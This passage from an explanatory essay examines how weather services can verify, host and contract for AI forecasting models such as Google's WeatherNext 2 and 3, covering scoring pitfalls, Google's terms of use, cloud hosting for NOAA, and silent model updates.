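The scoring method can decide which forecast provider wins. Eric Floehr, the founder of ForecastWatch, describes the company's public awards in Meteorological Technology International's *Turning forecast verification into a public benchmark*. An earlier method averaged each provider's rank on several measures. In about 44% of the combined categories, the winner by this method was less accurate on ForecastWatch's own accuracy scale than a provider it had beaten. This can happen when a provider narrowly wins several measures and loses another badly. Floehr's company sells this kind of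 measurement, so he has an interest in its success, but the problem is real, and a buyer should ask how a ranking combines its measures.

A forecast's score also depends on what it is compared with. A forecast that starts from one centre's estimate of the atmosphere tends to score well against that centre's later estimates, because both contain the same systematic errors. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore provide estimates from five centres to score against. An office choosing a model can avoid much of this problem by scoring forecasts against its own weather stations' measurements.

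A model's ranking on ordinary weather may be a poor guide to its performance in dangerous weather. *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents ExtremeWeatherBench, a shared set of extreme cases with the data and code to evaluate models on them. An office that uses these cases still has to guard against the forecaster's dilemma.

### Too few testers

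Publishing a model does not ensure that anyone will test it. Weather services have the most practical knowledge of what makes a forecast useful, but meteorological institutions made up only about 12% of the 42 teams in the AI Weather Quest.

Weather services have trouble finding staff for AI forecasting. Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues write in *Forecasting the Future* (2025) that services need people who can run AI models and interpret their output. Services that build their own models also need software developers and computing specialists, and must compete with large technology companies to hire them. Even in Europe, 17 national services have joined ECMWF to develop machine-learned forecasting because none of them can manage the change alone, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*.

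Some institutions may also prefer not to know about faults in their guidance. *Challenges of Operational Weather Forecast Verification and Evaluation* draws on workshops and polls with staff from six countries, who named limited resources and concern about damage to their reputation as obstacles to verification. A public service that finds a serious fault has to explain why it relied on the guidance earlier.

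Small services could share the work of preparing test cases. If ten services each prepared 20 difficult cases from their own region, all ten could test the next model on 200 cases. Each service would still need someone who could tell whether the results mattered locally.

### The cost of openness to developers

A developer may lose money by publishing a good model. Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* notes that forecasts have become more valuable to energy traders as wind and solar power have grown. Private companies now compete to sell them. If a company publishes its weights under a licence that permits commercial use, its rivals can sell forecasts from the model without paying to train it. Google can afford this more easily than a start-up that sells only forecasts, but its list of open weather models does not include WeatherNext 3.

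Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit auditors' access unless the law requires otherwise. They suggest ways to give auditors more than query access while protecting trade secrets. Auditors could run their own analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters, or work at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. They point out that international nuclear inspectors already work on site at sensitive facilities.

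Such arrangements suit a model whose developer depends on selling forecasts. They still provide poorer scrutiny than open weights, because the developer has some say in choosing the auditors and other researchers cannot easily repeat the auditors' work. A public service has considerable bargaining power before it signs a contract, and could at least insist on an archive of past forecasts and the right to publish its own test results. Google could easily have provided either for Flu Trends, and outsiders discovered from the archive alone that it was failing.

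### What outside testing cannot replace

Outsiders can measure how often a model fails and in what conditions, but the forecaster on duty must still judge whether it is failing in a particular case. After the Michigan study found that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, patients whose sepsis the model missed still needed a doctor or nurse who could recognise it without a warning.

Outside tests also come late. Hospitals had used Epic's model for years before Wong and colleagues published their results, and Wessel and colleagues' study of WeatherNext 2 appeared about a year after Google began using the model operationally. Until such tests are published, often only the experts who use the forecasts every day can notice a fault.

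An institution can use open weights to help those experts stay in practice. The ten-person office could run WeatherNext 2 on the past storms in its collection and show its forecasters the results after they had made their own forecasts. If the storms came from outside the model's training years, the forecasters would learn the model's faults from their own region's weather.

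## Who runs the model, and what hosting changes

Google keeps the weights of WeatherNext 3 and supplies only its forecasts, so an office can't run the model on past storms as it can with WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 3 is a *hosted model*, one that the provider runs on its own computers. An institution can run other models itself, either on its own machines or on computers rented from a cloud company.

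| | Own machines | Rented computers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the version | The institution | The institution | The provider |
| Who keeps past forecasts | The institution | The institution, on rented storage unless it keeps other copies | The provider, unless the institution saves them |
| What happens in an outage | The institution or its contractor repairs the machines | The institution waits, or runs the model elsewhere | The institution waits, or uses another model |
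| What happens in a contract dispute | The model keeps running | The institution can move the model, slowly | The institution may lose the model |
| Who may publish test results | Depends on the model's licence | Depends on the model's licence | Depends on the provider's terms |

The first two columns apply to institutions that built the model or have its weights under an open licence. A hospital that installs a supplier's secret model on its own machines has much less control.

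NOAA's public archive of AI forecasts shows why it is useful for an institution to run a model itself. NOAA found a minor fault in how it had set up GraphCast, so it regenerated the forecasts. The restored archive starts in January 2022 to avoid the years GraphCast was trained on. An institution that only received the forecasts would have had to ask the provider to regenerate them.

### The US National Weather Service rents computers

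In July 2026, NOAA announced that Google Cloud would be the main provider of computing for the National Weather Service's operational models. The Weather Service will still develop and manage the models, according to NOAA. Mitchell (2026), a Google vice president, writes in *Modernizing the skies* that Google will supply virtual machines, which are rented shares of its computers, to run NOAA's simulations. Mitchell also uses the announcement to praise the forecast of Hurricane Melissa by WeatherNext, Google's own forecasting model, so readers could easily confuse hosting NOAA's models with producing forecasts.

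The Weather Service had to replace its two supercomputers anyway. David Michaud, who directs its central operations, told FedScoop that the agency wanted flexibility more than the largest possible machine (*NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*). Physics-based and learned models need very different kinds of computing, and a fixed machine cannot easily switch from one to the other. NOAA also expects the cloud to provide newer chips, extra computing power in hurricane season, and fewer, shorter outages.

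The best evidence on outages comes from Britain, where the Met Office has run its supercomputing in Microsoft's cloud for more than a year. According to the Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting*, the new system was at least as reliable in its first year as the previous systems. But this is the customer's own account, and one year is too short to judge the risk of rare failures.

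The Weather Service keeps control of its models, their versions and its forecasts, but gives up control of the machines and, with that, some bargaining power. It could move its models to another company later. However, the move to Google Cloud will take until December 2027, about 17 months after the announcement, so threatening to leave would be little use in a dispute that starts in hurricane season.

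NOAA already relied on an outside company. General Dynamics Information Technology designed its present machines under a contract worth up to $505 million over ten years, according to ExecutiveGov. The more unusual risk is that Google will now supply several parts of the forecasting system. Google Cloud will run the physics-based models, NOAA built its learned model from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, and the hurricane specialists use DeepMind's forecasts. If a forecaster plans to use physics-based guidance when DeepMind's forecasts fail to arrive, somebody should check whether both depend on the same data centres.

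Standard cloud contracts offer little protection against a badly timed outage. Google promises 99.5% monthly uptime for Dataflow, a data-processing service, and if it falls short, the customer's only remedy is financial credits. That promise allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, which is longer than the hurricane centre takes to produce a forecast. NOAA may well have negotiated stricter terms.

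Renting can also move knowledge out of an institution. In a Met Office article, Holly Ellis of Amazon's cloud business, which also works with the agency, said it was hard to distinguish her team of architects from the agency's staff. That probably makes for good teamwork, but an institution should still know which essential jobs only the supplier's people can do, for the same reason that it tests its forecasters without the model.

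### The Met Office evaluates a model

The Met Office's agreement to assess WeatherNext 3 covers a model, not computers. Its forecasts and severe weather warnings still rely on physics-based models, so the Met Office could end the agreement without changing any public forecast.

The agreement gives Google something valuable. The Met Office says it wants to help outside partners understand what forecasters need from a model, and few people know this better than its own staff. The exchange seems fair if the Met Office can keep and publish its test results. The Met Office does not specify in its announcement who may publish, or whether its scientists can run the model on their own starting data.

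An evaluation can quickly turn into reliance. The National Hurricane Center signed a research agreement with Google. Its director, Michael Brennan, told NOAA that the agreement would help the center evaluate new cyclone models as they appeared. By October 2026, its specialists were following DeepMind's model closely on Isaias. A service should therefore settle its rights during the evaluation, while it can still withdraw easily.

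### How Google supplies WeatherNext 3

Google launched WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026. The model starts a new ensemble of 64 runs every hour. According to Google, four of each day's ensembles forecast 15 days ahead, and the rest forecast 48 hours ahead. Anyone with a Google account can request the data without a paid contract, and Google typically approves requests within five to seven working days.

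Users of the newer model receive forecasts but cannot send the model their own inputs. With the hosted version of the older model, WeatherNext 2, approved customers can supply their own starting conditions, including ones based on private observations or the US global model, according to Google's *Accessing WeatherNext on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Outsiders can therefore run more kinds of tests on WeatherNext 2 than on the newer model.

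The hourly forecasts also arrive hours after the conditions they start from. On the public schedule, a 15-day forecast that starts from midnight conditions arrives at about 07:45, and the shorter forecasts take a little over seven hours. These times are targets, and Google warns that late satellite or weather data can delay a forecast by an hour or more. It asks users to email if the delay exceeds an hour. An office with a three-hour deadline would have to use an older run, as hurricane specialists already do with slow physics-based models.

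Google's archive contains forecasts for 2026, and the company is adding 2024 and 2025. Forecasts for the added years may make the model look more accurate than it is. Google trained it with data that reflect a change ECMWF made in May 2026, so the training period probably runs into that year and includes the two before it. Forecasts issued since the launch are a better test, but they cover only three months so far.

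### Which tests Google's terms allow

Google sets the terms for using WeatherNext forecasts according to the time they are for. Forecasts for the future, or for a time less than an hour ago, count as real-time data and have their own terms. Forecasts for earlier times have the same Creative Commons licence as WeatherNext 2's weights, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. A forecast for noon tomorrow therefore becomes open at 1 p.m. tomorrow. Nobody can score a forecast before the event, so these terms are generous for ordinary verification.

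The real-time terms are stricter. Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) allow any internal use, and let users publish findings with a notice that the data are not approved for real-world use. Users may not post the live forecasts publicly, even if they recolour or crop the maps. The June 2025 version set the dividing line between real-time and older data at 48 hours. Google has since moved it to one hour, so users should check whether other clauses have changed too.

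Google also bars customers who run a model on Google Cloud, such as the hosted WeatherNext 2, from using the model or its forecasts to develop a "similar or competing product or service", using its outputs to replace it, or reverse engineering any part of it. Google words these bans as conditions on the hosted model, so they do not clearly cover WeatherNext 3's forecast data.

| Test | Position under the terms |
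|---|---|
| Score past WeatherNext 3 forecasts and publish the results | Permitted, with credit |
| Compare live WeatherNext 3 forecasts with the office's own, in private | Permitted |
| Post live WeatherNext 3 forecasts publicly, so that nobody can alter them later | Forbidden |
| Change the starting data in the hosted WeatherNext 2 | Permitted |
| Take the hosted WeatherNext 2 apart to see how it works | Forbidden |
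| Train a similar model on the hosted WeatherNext 2's forecasts | Forbidden, except in authorised fine-tuning |
| Train a model on past WeatherNext 3 forecasts | Probably permitted |
| Use test results from the hosted WeatherNext 2 to improve the office's own model | Unclear |

The last row matters to weather services that build their own learned models, as the Met Office does with FastNet. Suppose such a service finds that the hosted WeatherNext 2 predicts coastal rain better than its own model, and changes its model as a result. Google could argue that the service used the forecasts to develop a competing product. The service can avoid this argument by running the public weights, whose licences don't ban using forecasts this way.

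The line between testing and reverse engineering is also unclear. An auditor might change one input thousands of times to map how the forecast responds. Most scientists would call this testing, but a cautious lawyer might call it reverse engineering.

Whether users may publish benchmark results depends on how they get the forecasts. Google's *サービス固有の規約*, the Japanese version of its cloud service terms, allows customers to publish results if they include everything needed to repeat the test and allow Google to test their own products and publish those results. These conditions pose little risk to a public weather service. But WeatherNext 3 also feeds the weather service in Google Maps Platform, where customers need Google's written consent before they publish benchmarks, according to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms. An office that wants to publish should get the forecasts as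 data rather than through Google Maps Platform.

### When a model changes without warning

Forecasters who use a model for long enough learn its typical errors. They may know that it underestimates strong storms or predicts rain too early, and they correct for this without much thought. This skill is specific to the version of the model they have used.

Suppose that a model's peak winds are usually 10 knots too low, so a forecaster adds 10. The provider then updates the model, and its winds become 10 knots too high. Nobody tells the forecaster. For a storm with a true peak wind of 100 knots:

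| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 90 | 110 |
| Forecaster's correction | +10 | +10 |
| Issued forecast | 100 | 120 |
| Error in the issued forecast | 0 | 20 |

The model is wrong by 10 knots in both cases. The correction used to remove the error and now doubles it.

Even an update that improves the model can make a customer's forecasts worse. If the model's bias goes from 10 knots too low to 4 knots too high, the model has become more accurate, but a forecaster who still adds 10 knots will issue forecasts that are 14 knots too high. That error is larger than the old model's uncorrected error. The provider could still truthfully report that the update improved the model.

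An update the office doesn't know about can also make its verification record misleading. If 30 forecasts before the update were 10 knots too low and 30 after it were 10 knots too high, the average error is zero, and the model appears unbiased although it was biased the whole time. The office should restart its override log after a major update, but to do that it has to know when the update happened.

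A large change in bias soon becomes obvious, but a small one may take longer to notice. Suppose the bias goes from 3 knots too low to 3 knots too high, and individual errors have a spread of 12 knots. The office would need just over 30 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Successive forecasts of one storm are not independent, so detecting it could take more than a season.

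An office can check whether a hosted model has changed without waiting for a storm. If it can send inputs to the model, it can submit the same past case every week and see whether the forecast changes by more than the usual variation between runs. If it receives only forecasts, it can track the average difference between them and another model's forecasts. A sudden jump in that difference probably means that one of the models has changed, though unusual weather can also cause it.

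A model can behave differently when its input data changes, even if the model itself stays the same. WeatherNext 2 starts from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere, and ECMWF updated its forecasting system on 12 May 2026. Google's *Model deprecation* warns that users may see "some accuracy regression" as a result. Google was right to warn them, but forecasters also need to know whether the predicted winds are now too strong or too weak, and where. An office that ran WeatherNext 2 on its own machines with ECMWF's data could have the same problem, so owning a fixed version would only partly protect it.

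A provider can also withdraw a hosted model. In July 2026 Google deprecated the forecast datasets from GraphCast and GenCast on two of its data services and advised users to move to WeatherNext 3. Anyone who depended on the older models can still run them because their weights are public, but users of WeatherNext 3 would not have that option if Google withdrew it.

### The case for hosting

Hosting is still the sensible choice for many institutions. A small weather service can get an hourly global ensemble without buying a computer or hiring anyone to maintain the model. The 2025 real-time terms make the data free, although Google can start charging with a month's notice. By comparison, Google requires customers who run the hosted WeatherNext 2 to have graphics processors with 80 GB of memory. A service that ran the full model itself would probably need similar hardware, and staff to keep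 it running overnight.

A good provider also does upkeep that a small office might neglect. After ECMWF's update, Google could offer its users a newer model trained on the changed data. An office with its own copy of WeatherNext 2 would have had to notice the problem, measure it and perhaps retrain the model. A badly run office could keep using its old copy for years.

Poorer countries may have the most to gain. Google argues in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) that high-resolution forecasts have been too expensive for much of Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region because they needed supercomputers. If a country's alternative is a coarse forecast or none, it should not refuse a better one because it cannot inspect the model.

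Such a country still needs to test the forecasts locally. Google reports that WeatherNext 3 improved a standard score for probability forecasts of rain by up to 60% at short lead times when judged against NASA's satellite estimates, but by only up to 10% when judged against rain gauges. The model was trained on the satellite estimates, which may explain part of the gap. Gauges measure the rain that reaches the ground, which is what matters to farmers, so a few dozen reliable ones would be a good investment for a weather service that adopts the model.

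Access can also depend on decisions made elsewhere. The June 2025 terms bar residents of Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, among others, from using the real-time data. Google also tells everyone to defer to their national weather service's warnings, but if that service relies mainly on WeatherNext 3, its warnings would be based largely on the same model.

### What to ask for in a contract

The 2025 terms for real-time data show how little a user gets by default. Google may change or discontinue the data whenever it likes, and promises only to try to give reasonable notice. Changes to the terms usually take effect 14 days after Google posts them. If Google ends a user's rights, the user must delete the real-time data and tell everyone who received services based on them to stop using those services. Google's total liability is $500. These are understandable terms for free experimental data,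 but a service that issues hurricane warnings needs better ones:

1. The provider should label every forecast with the exact version of the model, and keep the old version running beside the new one for long enough to compare them. For a hurricane office, that means a full season.
2. It should give at least 60 days' notice of a change, including changes to the data that go into the model. The notice should say how the errors will change, by region and type of weather. Urgent repairs could be an exception, if the provider reports them the same day.
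3. The institution should receive a copy of every forecast to store on its own system, and keep the copies after the contract ends. It should also get hindcasts from each new version, with the dates of the training data.
4. It should have the right to test the model, publish the results without the provider's approval and use them to improve its own models.
5. It should have a fallback model that it can run without the provider, preferably on other computers and from other starting data. WeatherNext 2's public weights could serve, but only if staff practise the switch.

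The 60-day period is a judgement, and an office that forecasts sales could accept a much shorter one. Running two versions costs the provider money, so it will probably charge for the first item. Archived forecasts and the right to publish should cost it very little, so a buyer has good reason to consider other providers if it refuses both.

A fallback model reduces how often forecasters must work without any model, but an office still needs forecasters with enough skill to judge whether the fallback is right during an outage.

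Small countries have little power to negotiate with a company of Google's size. They could ask for these terms as a group, or ask a larger weather service to include them in its own agreement. The Met Office and NOAA are in a good position to help, because Google wants their forecasters' advice.
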